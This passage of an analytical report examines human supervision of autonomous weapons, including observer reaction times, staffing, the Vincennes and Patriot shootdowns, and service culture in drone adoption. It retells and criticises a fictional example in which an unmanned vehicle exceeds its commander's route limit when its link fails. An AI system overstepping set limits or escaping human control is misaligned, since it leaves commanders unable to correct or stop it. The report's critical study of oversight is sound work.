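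On land, the simplest protection is to keep people some distance from a moving or armed robot. This hardly hinders a robot clearing mines, but it prevents one from picking up a wounded soldier or giving covering fire from a few metres away. The American soldiers surveyed by Mezzacappa and colleagues seem to have understood this, as they wanted both close support and emergency stops.

That survey is more relevant here than the Australian one, which covered cadets' views on deploying in a team with robots but not on driving in a convoy with an unmanned truck or sailing beside an unmanned boat. Neither survey separated fear of collision from the other objections, so they cannot show which objection matters most on land or at sea.

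There are better grounds for thinking that workload matters everywhere. In *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), who work on training for the US Navy, identify communication, trust and workload as the main difficulties for mixed teams in general. They note that good human teammates know each other's jobs and help without being asked, which machines could not reliably do in 2020. In *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, Tharrett, Pittaluga and colleagues (2020), four students at the Naval Postgraduate School, make a similar argument about special operations troops. They warn that a clumsy interface distracts the soldier from the battle and makes the drones less useful. Both papers draw on earlier research and do not measure what sailors or soldiers think.

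Workload may also be more dangerous for soldiers on foot than for pilots. A pilot who looks down at a tablet for five seconds usually has an autopilot and empty sky around her, but a soldier who does so in a street may miss someone about to shoot her or a robot reversing towards her.

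## Observers who can take control (human-on-the-loop)

Armed forces often respond to doubts about an autonomous machine by putting a human on the loop, an observer who takes control only if something goes wrong. This is meant to keep human judgement available without someone having to steer the machine constantly. How well this works depends mostly on what the observer can see and how much time she has to act.

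### How a takeover works

Suppose an armed unmanned boat is patrolling a strait. The observer's screen shows the boat's position, its planned route, any faults, and a map on which software has labeled the other vessels. If she sees only the labels, she has little chance of catching the software's mistakes, because a fishing boat that it mislabels as a missile craft will look like any other missile craft on her map. Live video or a second radar lets her check the labels.

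Engineers and commanders set limits in advance, such as the edge of the patrol area or a minimum distance from other vessels, and the boat alerts the observer when it reaches one so that she can intervene. In other cases, she has to notice the problem herself, such as children on the deck of the target. Nobody can program an alarm for a situation that nobody foresaw, which is when people most want an observer.

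The observer can then stop the attack or steer the boat herself. Stopping it may take one button and little knowledge, but to steer she has to know the boat's speed and heading, what is nearby, and what the software was about to do. Pilots hand over an aircraft with a short spoken exchange that confirms who has the controls. A boat needs some equivalent. Otherwise, the observer and the software may both try to steer, or neither may.

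The software must also specify, before the boat leaves port, what it will do if it loses its link. An aircraft can circle or fly home, and a ground vehicle can usually stop, but a boat that stops may drift into a shipping lane. For an armed system, someone must also decide whether it may keep attacking without the link. If it may, the human can intervene only while the radio works, and an enemy can remove that control by jamming it; otherwise, the enemy can use the same jamming to stop the attack.

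### An invented example: thirteen seconds and a water truck

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to define "meaningful" human control of weapons. One common element is that the operator has a way to intervene and enough time to understand the information and decide.

Sergeant Okafor watches a munition that circles over a road and picks its own targets. It selects a water truck, which its software has misclassified as a rocket launcher, and begins a 10-second dive.

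| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Okafor notices that the munition has chosen a target | 2 |
| She works out that the "launcher" is a water truck | 6 |
| She decides to stop the attack and presses the button | 2 |
| The signal reaches the munition | 1 |
| The munition pulls out of its dive | 2 |
| Total | 13 |

Okafor is alert and makes the right decision, but she is three seconds too late. Faster reactions would hardly help, because she spends nearly half of the time understanding the picture. Announcing the target earlier would help much more. If the munition had to display its choice for 20 seconds before diving, she would have 30 seconds and could finish with 17 to spare. However, a real launcher might drive off during that delay.

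The same 13 seconds would matter less with a human in the loop. If the strike needed Okafor's approval, the unit would lose a target because she was slow. With her on the loop, the strike goes ahead before she can stop it and kills the people around the truck.

### Aboard, alongside or far away

An observer on board does not depend on a radio link and can feel vibrations or look out of a window. But putting someone aboard defeats one of the main purposes of an unmanned craft, which is to keep people out of danger. Armed forces therefore put observers aboard mostly during tests.

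When AI flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in mock dogfights in September 2023, safety pilots were on board ready to switch it off. The aircraft also disconnects experimental software automatically if it flies outside set limits. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, reported that the pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

This is a good result, but from a small sample. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and not all of them were dogfights. Even if all 21 had needed no intervention, the true rate of flights needing one could plausibly have been as high as 13%. The safety pilots could also have done little about some dangers. The two jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other at a reported 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, too little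 time for anyone to notice a mistake, understand it and act. In those passes, safety depended mainly on limits that engineers had set beforehand and on working up gradually from easier manoeuvres.

Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, flew in the X-62A for about an hour in May 2024, with a safety pilot in the other seat. He told reporters he had seen enough to trust this kind of AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. But the flight tested how well the AI could fly, which doesn't show that it can tell a friendly jet from an enemy one.

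The US Navy has kept small crews on some of its large unmanned test vessels. The Pentagon announced in June 2021 that one of these, Nomad, had travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, 98% of them autonomously. The Panama Canal, where the canal's own pilots take charge of ships of this size, would account for roughly half of the remaining 88 or so miles. Measuring autonomy by distance tends to overstate it, because most of the miles are open water, while the difficult decisions come in harbours and busy channels.

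People aboard a ship also maintain the engines, so the Navy cannot send them ashore merely because the navigation software works. Congress has required the Navy to show that the machinery of its planned large unmanned vessels can run for 720 hours without maintenance. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that "lightly manned" might describe these ships better than "unmanned", at least in their early years.

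Sea Hunter, a smaller Navy vessel, sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back under an intermediate arrangement. It had no permanent crew, but an escort ship followed it, and personnel from the escort boarded briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems. Escorts keep observers close without stationing them aboard, but every unmanned vessel then needs a crewed one to follow it.

| | Aboard | On an escort | At a distance |
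|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer can sense | Instruments, outside view, sound and motion | Outside view of the craft, plus its data | Whatever the link carries |
| If the link fails | Still able to take control | May be able to board, slowly | Has no control |
| Danger to the observer | Same as a normal crew | Somewhat less | Usually little |
| Main use so far | Testing | Long test voyages | Operations |

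An observer aboard would also satisfy the strike controllers who wanted a pilot to share their danger. That advantage disappears when the service moves her to a control room, as it will normally want to do once testing ends. Service members may therefore lose the trust they gained while a safety pilot was aboard.

### An invented example: ten craft around the clock

Suppose a navy wants to watch ten unmanned patrol craft at all hours. Each observer works 40 hours a week, which leave, illness and training reduce to 32 hours on duty. With one observer per craft, the navy must fill 10 × 24 × 7 = 1,680 hours a week, which takes 53 people. If each observer watches five craft, that falls to 336 hours, which takes 11 people.

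People cannot watch a quiet screen attentively for a whole shift. If observers alternate between watching and other work, each can watch for only 16 hours a week, which roughly doubles both numbers.

| | One observer per craft | One observer per five craft |
|---|---|---|
| Observer-hours needed each week | 1,680 | 336 |
| Staff, if they watch throughout their duty hours | 53 | 11 |
| Staff, if they watch for half of their duty hours | 105 | 21 |

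The navy would need the same 53 people to steer the craft remotely, with one operator per craft. Assigning one observer to each craft therefore saves no staff, however good the software is. A service that hopes to reduce staff has to give each observer several machines.

The drawback of this saving is that several craft may need the observer at once. If each craft needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, then when one of an observer's five craft needs help, the chance that at least one of the other four does too is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In practice the problems would often be linked, because a storm, a jammer or an enemy attack would affect all five craft at once, just when the observer is most needed. Some fighter pilots have much the same worry about the workload of directing drone wingmen.

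### What US policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons makes a general demand for human judgement but does not require an observer. It also sets conditions that are important when an observer is present. The display must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions they perform and which the system performs. It must give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

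A further rule requires the weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Firlej and Taeihagh call this a classic case of direct control, in which the machine depends on a person at a particular moment. They contrast it with indirect control, which comes from design and testing and gives people grounds to trust the system's performance. By implication, a weapon that has strayed outside its limits and lost its link to the operator should end the engagement, since nobody can give it further input.

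Supervision also affects how much scrutiny a new weapon gets. American policy requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, for which a human has selected the targets. It also exempts supervised weapons that fire only at objects and defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed unmanned craft against sudden or massed attacks. It does not exempt supervised weapons that seek out enemies to attack, or supervised guns that defend a base by firing at people. The policy thus relaxes the review for supervised weapons that defend against missiles and drones, but not for those used in offensive combat. Service members draw a similar line when they accept an automatic gun on a ship but want a human to decide on attacks.

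The text did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The deadline was 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security complained that people routinely confuse "operator-supervised" systems with semi-autonomous and other kinds. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest known.

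The update could weaken the observer's position without mentioning observers. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. Testing is how a service learns whether its observers can intervene in time, so shorter tests might leave observers with a stop button that nobody is sure works. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had already signalled that year, before the order, that it would reassess earlier restraints on military AI.

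### What service members think of it

Hardly any studies have asked military personnel directly about systems that a human observes and can take control of. Turunen and Keinonen's Finnish survey of general staff officers comes closest. Turunen and Keinonen use the term "human-on-the-loop" for the human involvement that the officers wanted.

The officers' comments fit "human in the loop" thinking better, in which people always have the last word. Many wrote that responsibility for lethal force should always lie with a human, and Turunen and Keinonen connect these comments with that thinking. An observer on the loop does not quite have the last word, because the machine attacks if she says nothing. None of the six statements in the survey described someone who watches a weapon and can stop it. The closest one proposed that advanced AI could independently manage limited operations, "including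 giving orders to soldiers", which reverses the usual positions of human and machine. One reply suggested that AI might give orders to autonomous systems but not to people.

The survey is good evidence that these officers, most of whom had served for ten to fifteen years, wanted humans involved, but poor evidence that they would be content with an observer. When answering, the officers also had to assume that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which probably made them more likely to agree.

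Turunen and Keinonen add that the decision remains with a human because a commander still decides to use the AI-operated weapon. But that is equally true of a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. If the original order is enough to keep the decision with a human, the observer is unnecessary, and it is hard to see what the officers were insisting on.

An American survey is weaker still as evidence of military opinion. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, questioned 12 employees of the defence contractor Sonalysts, all with military backgrounds and experience of command and control. The company wanted advice on building a simulated environment for research on teams of people and AI. The answers can inform the simulator's design, but they cannot show how many service members prefer being in the loop to being on it. McCarthy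 and colleagues also assumed that AI would eventually work as a peer, which is an odd description of a system that a person monitors and may have to switch off.

The larger surveys mostly omit human-on-the-loop control. Australian cadets' willingness fell most between the part-automated robot and the area-limited one, and a supervised robot would fall between those two. In Lushenko's experiment, "shared" control could mean either that a person approves each strike or that she can veto it. A researcher could resolve much of this uncertainty by describing the same armed robot to three groups of soldiers, telling one group that a person must approve each strike, another that a person can stop the robot, and the third that nobody can do either.

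### Does an observer make autonomy acceptable?

People object to autonomous weapons because software may misjudge an unusual situation and because nobody seems to be accountable for the result. The argument for having an observer who can take control is that she can catch the misjudgement and be held accountable. The machine still supplies speed and endurance, so the unit loses little by having her there.

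The argument works only if the observer would catch the machine's mistake. She needs enough time, a source of information other than the machine's own conclusions, and permission to stop an attack without being punished for excessive caution. The argument is also less persuasive to people who think a human must decide on each killing. Letting an attack proceed may count as a decision, but only if she was looking at the target and had time to stop it.

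Even conscientious observers have trouble staying attentive. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on the work of radar operators. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. More reliable machines make this problem worse because observers have fewer errors to find. If a patrol craft makes a serious error once in 1,000 hours, an observer who watches one craft for 16 hours a week will see an error about every 62 weeks. Long stretches without errors also encourage automation bias.

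She also loses practice. Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job, taking over when something has gone wrong, while removing the daily work that kept them good at it. An observer who has not steered a boat for six months may have to take one over in a crowded channel at night. Simulators can restore some of this skill, and a service can make its observers steer by hand every week, but both take time that the automation was supposed to save. Training people in what to expect of the machine is harder. In a 2021 report summarised by McCarthy and colleagues, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine listed research on calibrating people's expectations of autonomous teammates as a task for six to ten years ahead.

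Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon's sergeant because a quirk in its software makes it favour familiar data. The soldiers think it has grown fond of him. A soldier who believes this would predict the vehicle's behaviour badly in a new place.

The observer may also take the blame for failures she could not have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a civilian example from March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver was looking down until about a second before the impact.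 She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors did not charge the company.

She bore some of the blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had given her a long, monotonous task with no colleague in the car to keep her alert, and relied on her to brake in an emergency. An army that posts an observer mainly so that someone will be responsible does not make its weapon safer, and may make it more dangerous if engineers become less careful because they expect the observer to catch their mistakes.

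Observers can still be useful despite these objections. Many failures develop slowly, such as a boat drifting off course over ten minutes, and an observer can handle these well. She can also call off an attack because of news the machine cannot receive, such as a ceasefire. The objections apply mainly to sudden errors in fast attacks, where an observer may reassure people more than she protects them.

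### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system was among the most automated in the world, but it was the captain who decided to fire. Sailors told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military identification code. The ship's recordings later showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

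The captain had less than four minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

This is evidence against the idea that human judgement reliably corrects machines, since the crew was wrong about what its instruments recorded. It doesn't show that Aegis would not have fired on the airliner in automatic mode, because the system then fires according to criteria that the crew sets, and this crew believed it was facing a fighter. The captain was also in the loop rather than on it, so he had more control than an observer would, and the case gives no reason to expect an observer with less control to do better.

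The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, failed in the other direction during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The aircraft's identification signal had not been working properly, and the battery lacked the communications to check with its headquarters. On 2 April a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. By most accounts, the Patriot crew had responded to a false missile track by ordering its launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the system then fired without a further human decision.

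A US Defense Science Board review found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made some sense for a system built to meet heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that questioned every track would be overwhelmed. But in 2003 there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky, so operators needed to question the software more often than their training suggested.

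| | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A missile that homes in on radars | A ballistic missile |
| What it was | An airliner | A friendly jet | A friendly jet |
| Human role | Captain decided to fire | Crew accepted the classification and fired | Crew made the launchers ready; the system fired |
| Time to decide | Under four minutes | About one minute | Very little |

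Better information would have helped the crews in both cases, whereas telling them to trust the machine more might have saved only the airliner, and telling them to trust it less might have saved only the Tornado. Someone aboard the Vincennes with no other duties could have read the aircraft's altitude off a screen twice and seen that it was climbing, and a working link to headquarters might have identified the Tornado. An observer is most useful when she has a different source of information from the weapon and is not fighting another battle at the same time.

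The incidents give less support to the worry about blame. The Navy did not court-martial the captain of the Vincennes, and it later gave him a medal for his time in command. The United States eventually paid compensation to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Armed forces may protect their operators more readily than Uber protected its driver, at least when the dead are foreigners. An observer might therefore be as likely to escape deserved blame as to be blamed unfairly.

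### Command in place of supervision

Hepworth and colleagues think constant supervision is the wrong model for war. A weapon that a person must watch needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and loses the speed that made autonomy attractive. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. The idea comes from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, then leaving them to work out how. A human commander would give a robot a purpose, limits and conditions for reporting back, and the robot would act by itself within them.

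Devitt introduced the term "advance control directives" in a 2023 paper, which modelled them on the instructions that patients leave for doctors in case they cannot speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues' later proposal ties the term more closely to existing military doctrine.

In their fictional example, a soldier is badly wounded, the threat of missiles rules out a helicopter, and the commander orders an unmanned ground vehicle to carry him to surgery. The vehicle's software offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly hidden one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2% to 3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the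 commander fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the link returns, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

In this story the vehicle did what a sensible driver would do, but it exceeded its limit the first time the limit mattered and nobody could be consulted. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. The same behaviour would be alarming if the vehicle were hunting an enemy team and the limit were the edge of a village. It would also seem to break the American rule that a weapon unable to stay within its limits must end the engagement or get further input before continuing.

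The example of evacuating the wounded makes the proposal look safer than it is, because most service members already accept machines in that role and disagree about using them to attack. Hepworth and colleagues say their model extends to autonomous weapons, but they do not work through a case in which the robot has to decide whether to kill someone.

Mission command works because a lieutenant knows what her colonel wants, including much that he never said. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured this shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has measured, formalised or even defined the machine's. They still upgrade Robert Bunker's 2020 answer to whether machines could meet the requirement for shared understanding from "yes and no" to "yes", in the sense of functional confidence, mainly on the basis of the evacuation story. That story cannot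 show that real robots will understand their orders, because its writers decided that the robot would.

Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to robots, because a machine cannot trust its commander. The commander's confidence in the machine may be enough for a well-tested vehicle on a familiar kind of task. But armies give human subordinates freedom partly because those subordinates can object to a bad order and will face consequences if they abuse their discretion. A robot's designers would have to build in a substitute for each of these safeguards. Hepworth and colleagues suggest giving robots ranks to show what they are fit to do, but a rank would not replace either safeguard.

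The proposal addresses two problems that supporters of observers often overlook, jamming and staffing. If ten craft contact their commander only when they reach a limit, she does not need a room full of people watching screens. She then exercises her judgement mostly before the mission, as a submarine captain does before firing a torpedo. Rasmussen, the former NATO head, would presumably still consider her out of the loop.

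An army can combine the two approaches by giving the machine mission orders and keeping an observer who can stop an attack whenever the link works. To test this, it could equip unmanned vehicles with simulated weapons, cut their communications at random, and count how often they exceeded their limits. It could then show commanders the full record and count how often they would have allowed the vehicles to do so.

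## How attitudes and service identity shape adoption

Attitudes affect adoption only when somebody acts on them, and the cadets and controllers who answer surveys are seldom the people best placed to act. An armed force can therefore buy a drone that most of its members distrust or decline to buy one they would welcome.

Senior officials decide what to fund and how much a machine may do. In 2010 Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, directed nearly $50 million towards improving technology that lets one person control several drones at once. By 2014 the Air Force had not complied, according to *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (Scharre, 2014). Scharre also reports that the Army prohibited using unmanned vehicles to evacuate casualties, a job American soldiers later told researchers they wanted robots to do.

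Each service chooses who may operate a system. The Air Force trained officers to fly the Predator, while the Army gave the Gray Eagle, an almost identical aircraft, to enlisted soldiers. Units then decide whether to use the systems they receive. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes units that left their Shadow reconnaissance drones behind when they deployed to combat.

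One general with a budget can therefore influence adoption more than many sceptical lieutenants, at least until the equipment arrives. After that, the lieutenants have a great deal of influence because they can choose not to use it.

### Beliefs behind the American arsenal

In their 2025 book *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald, who surveyed the strike controllers, ask why the United States invested so heavily in remotely piloted aircraft when it could have bought more mines, missiles or cheap drones. They argue that beliefs and service identities influenced which technologies the country chose to build. The publisher's summary from the Hoover Institution, where Schneider works, contrasts this answer with explanations based on what a country can build.

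One of these beliefs is that technology changes war in sudden leaps, and that whoever exploits a leap first will win. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, did much to spread it. Rhodes's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* describes how Marshall's office translated Soviet research on automation in the 1980s, and how Marshall cultivated junior officers and civilians who later held senior posts. The other belief, which gained strength after Vietnam, is that the American public will not tolerate heavy casualties, so machines that keep troops out of danger give leaders more freedom to act.

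The two beliefs lead people to favour different weapons. Those who expect a military revolution want to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which a missile may do as well as a drone. Those worried about casualties want fewer Americans within the enemy's reach. Hutto's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* describes advocates of each view competing for money. Marshall and others who expected a revolution did well after the 1991 Gulf War, and those worried about casualties gained after September 2001.

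A belief also needs a champion and available money before it can shape what the military buys. The services then have to accept the equipment, and they prefer equipment that suits their idea of themselves. The Reaper did well on all these counts. It kept its crew out of danger, it struck precisely, and an officer still flew it with a stick. But Schneider and Macdonald think the resulting arsenal is poorly suited to a war like Ukraine's, where forces use up cheap drones in enormous numbers.

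The book draws on documents and on interviews with people who made these decisions, including the former defence secretary William Perry. These sources are good evidence of how officials understood their choices, but weaker evidence of what they would have bought with different beliefs, since people looking back may remember the ideas behind a decision better than the budget discussions.

### What the reviewers dispute

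Rhodes, who worked at the research organisation RAND for 25 years, thinks the book pays too little attention to what commanders needed. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could watch a place for longer than manned aircraft could. A commander hunting insurgents would have wanted that ability whatever he believed about military revolutions.

The objection is strong, but demand doesn't explain everything about the Predator. Commanders needed an aircraft that could stay up for a long time, but they did not particularly need an officer on the ground with a joystick. Rhodes suggests that culture and procurement rules have more influence in peacetime, while the need to adapt often matters more in wartime. This compromise fits the evidence fairly well.

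Coventry (2026), reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, complains that the book almost ignores the CIA, which he credits with pioneering the Predator. The complaint is unsurprising in a CIA journal, but he is right that the agency would be a very good test of the book's argument. It had no large corps of fighter pilots whose careers depended on sitting in a cockpit. If it adopted drones sooner than the Air Force did, using the same technology, that would suggest that identity matters, though the evidence would be much weaker if the CIA moved faster because it had a more urgent need or simpler purchasing rules. The omission therefore leaves the argument untested in an important case.

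Hutto finds the book's account of causes "somewhat ambiguous". Schneider and Macdonald give a lot of credit to champions such as Marshall, but the champions succeeded only when a war made their preferred technology look useful, so the wars may have been the main cause of adoption.

Another problem with identity as an explanation is that it can account for opposite outcomes. Fighter pilots have dominated the Air Force's leadership, yet the service acquired most of the large armed drones. Schneider and Macdonald attribute this to the Air Force's insecurity as an independent service, which led it to claim new missions before a rival could. If so, identity made the Air Force both reluctant to adopt drones and eager to own them. Both can be true, but a theory that allows for either outcome should predict which one will occur.

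### Pilots and the officers who lost their sails

A pilot who resists drones may sincerely doubt their value. Scharre cites psychological research on "identity-protective cognition", the tendency to dismiss information that would put people at odds with a group they depend on. A pilot may therefore find a successful test of an unmanned fighter unconvincing, while a colleague in the infantry finds the same test impressive.

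A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares today's pilots to the US Navy's line officers in the nineteenth century. Line officers commanded the ship and, under sail, also controlled how it moved. On steamships, engineers below decks took over that second job. In 1869 a board controlled by line officers condemned the steamship *Wampanoag* and her sister ships as "scarcely more than naval trash", although the *Wampanoag* had handled well in bad weather and set a speed record. Nine years later, more than 300 line officers signed a letter blaming the quarrel between the two groups on the engineers' discontent with their "inevitable secondary importance". The Navy began building a modern steel fleet only in 1883, years after its rivals.

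But the board had some respectable reasons for caution. Coal was expensive, the United States had few places overseas to load it, and the Navy's budget had shrunk after the Civil War, so a peacetime captain on a long cruise could reasonably want sails. The letter is better evidence of a fight over status than the board's verdict on the *Wampanoag* was, because the letter is openly about rank.

In naval aviation, status has depended on flying the aircraft. Naval flight officers sit in the same aircraft as the pilot and typically operate the sensors and weapons. In the 1960s they ran the same risks as pilots but could not command squadrons because they did not do the flying. Automation that takes over the flying could threaten a pilot's status in the same way, even if she stays in the cockpit.

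Danger also brings status in the armed forces. RAND's *Considering Military Culture and Values When Adopting AI* (2020) recounts that combat veterans were outraged when the Pentagon announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone pilots. The department withdrew the medal and instead added an "R", for remote, to some noncombat awards. This didn't change the number of drones, but it gave young officers an indication of how the armed forces valued the people who flew them.

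The Navy's experience with DASH, an unmanned anti-submarine helicopter of the 1960s, is a more direct example of identity affecting a programme. Pilots did not want to work with it, so ships' officers flew it as an extra duty, often with little training and for only a few months at a time. Congress stopped funding it once manned helicopters had improved. DASH also crashed often, partly because of faulty electronics, so its operators had practical reasons to dislike it. But if the Navy had assigned trained, full-time crews, it would have learned more about whether the machine could be fixed.

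In *Winged Luddites*, serving officers Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch (2022) blame aviators for slowing the Navy's progress towards armed carrier drones. The X-47B, an experimental unmanned jet, landed itself on a carrier so precisely that its repeated touchdowns in the same place dented the deck. The Navy ended the programme in 2015 and chose the unarmed MQ-25, which refuels manned fighters so they can fly further.

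That choice is consistent with officers protecting their profession, but also with a navy that was short of tankers and wanted an easier first project. Spataro and colleagues count aviators in senior posts (26% of admirals in 2015), but that doesn't show that those aviators opposed drones or acted out of loyalty to their profession. Spataro and colleagues concede that being an aviator doesn't determine a person's view. All three have worked in aviation, and two flew in the F/A-18, so they are not outsiders attacking a rival group.

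### The "U-shaped" curve

Resistance may also vary with rank. In April 2015 Major General Robert Dyess, who directed force development for the US Army, described acceptance of unmanned systems as a "U-shaped" curve, as Vergun (2015) reported in *Dyess*. Young soldiers, at one end, had grown up with computerised products and accepted the machines. Senior leaders, at the other, saw that unmanned trucks could reduce a convoy's need for drivers and fuel. The sceptics at the bottom were senior sergeants and field-grade officers (majors to colonels), combat veterans who had learned to rely on the person beside them. Dyess thought their support would be "the tipping point".

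Dyess gave no figures, so the curve is one general's impression. Lushenko's surveys offer some support for its left side, since cadets trusted military AI more than war college students did, and most of those students are field-grade officers. None of the surveys described so far compares colonels with generals. Dyess was also speaking at an industry association's robotics conference, where a general responsible for planning the Army's equipment was unlikely to say that his fellow generals had doubts.

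Even if the curve was accurate, it could have several causes. If scepticism belonged to one generation, acceptance in the middle ranks should have risen since 2015, because the majors of that year have retired or become senior leaders. If it comes with the job, because majors and sergeants have to make new equipment work, the enthusiastic privates of 2015 are probably sceptics now. If combat is the cause, veterans should be more sceptical than people of the same rank who have never fought. A survey could separate these explanations by recording age, rank and combat experience, and questioning the same people again some years later.

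The sceptics may doubt these systems because they have seen bad equipment. Dyess said that soldiers won't want to give back a system that works, while one that doesn't work ends up in a "conex box", a metal shipping container.

### Two services with nearly the same drone

The Army and the Air Force are useful to compare because their aircraft, the Gray Eagle and the Predator respectively, are so alike. Scharre points out that each service accepted a practice the other resisted.

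| Practice, as of 2014 | Air Force | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Flying combat missions from bases in the United States | Accepted | Resisted |
| One operator controlling several aircraft | Resisted | Planned |
| Operators | Officers, with a stick | Enlisted soldiers, with a keyboard and mouse |

Scharre argues that the Air Force and the Army resisted different practices because each has its own idea of what its members are for. Air Force leaders see themselves as people who fly aircraft, which letting software do the flying threatens, while soldiers see themselves as people who deploy to war, so operating a drone from Nevada threatens their identity. A general dislike of change does not explain the difference, because it should have led both services to resist both practices. Immature technology does not explain it either, because the technology should have been about equally unready for both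 services.

The Army's preference for deploying drone operators meant that it needed roughly two more at home for each one deployed, so that it could rotate them. An internal Army study in 2011 confirmed that remote operations were more efficient, and Scharre proposed that operators waiting at home could fly extra missions from there. But the Army also feared that it would lose its drones to the Air Force if it copied the Air Force's methods, a concern more about bureaucratic territory than identity. There is a practical argument for deployment as well, since deployed operators can meet in person with the troops they support.

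The services' actions complicate the comparison. The Air Force tested a station for controlling several Predators in September 2005, and the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* quotes a test officer who said the pilots were impressed. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that the system became operational in March 2006 and was used to fly a mission over Iraq. One pilot could attack with one Predator while three others flew near stationary targets. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, so the system reduced the crew for four Predators from eight people to five.

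The Air Force then seldom used the station in operations, according to Aviation Week's *Tasking Tools Break “One Crew, One UAV” Paradigm*. At least one senior officer supported the idea. In 2009 General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, called having one crew for each Predator "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”* (2009). Scharre acknowledges that clumsy displays and too many simultaneous tasks frustrated crews in early experiments. Workload modelling also suggests that a pilot can manage two drones comfortably in quiet conditions but is overloaded about a fifth of the time with four.

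Technical problems were reason enough to shelve the 2006 system, but a poor reason to leave Gates's $50 million unspent, because that money was meant to fix them. Air Force officials told Scharre informally that they saw the technology as an investment for the "decade after next". This is the best evidence that something besides engineering held the technology back, although the Air Force was at war and short of pilots, so it may also have had nobody to spare for experiments.

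The Army seems to have been readier to accept the idea of one operator controlling several drones than to put it into practice. Scharre expected a new ground station in 2015 to let one operator control two Gray Eagles. That year the Pentagon's operational test office tested a company with twelve aircraft and six of the new stations. DOT&E's *MQ-1C Gray Eagle Unmanned Aircraft System* reports problems as minor as uncomfortable headsets and a drifting cursor, but doesn't mention one person flying two aircraft. Defense One's *Soldiers receive new ground control tech for drones* (2017) still described one person controlling several drones as something new software would make possible. Scharre's comparison therefore shows a difference in what the services said they wanted, and perhaps in what they would pay for, but not that the Army flew several drones per operator while the Air Force refused.

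### What has changed in multi-aircraft control

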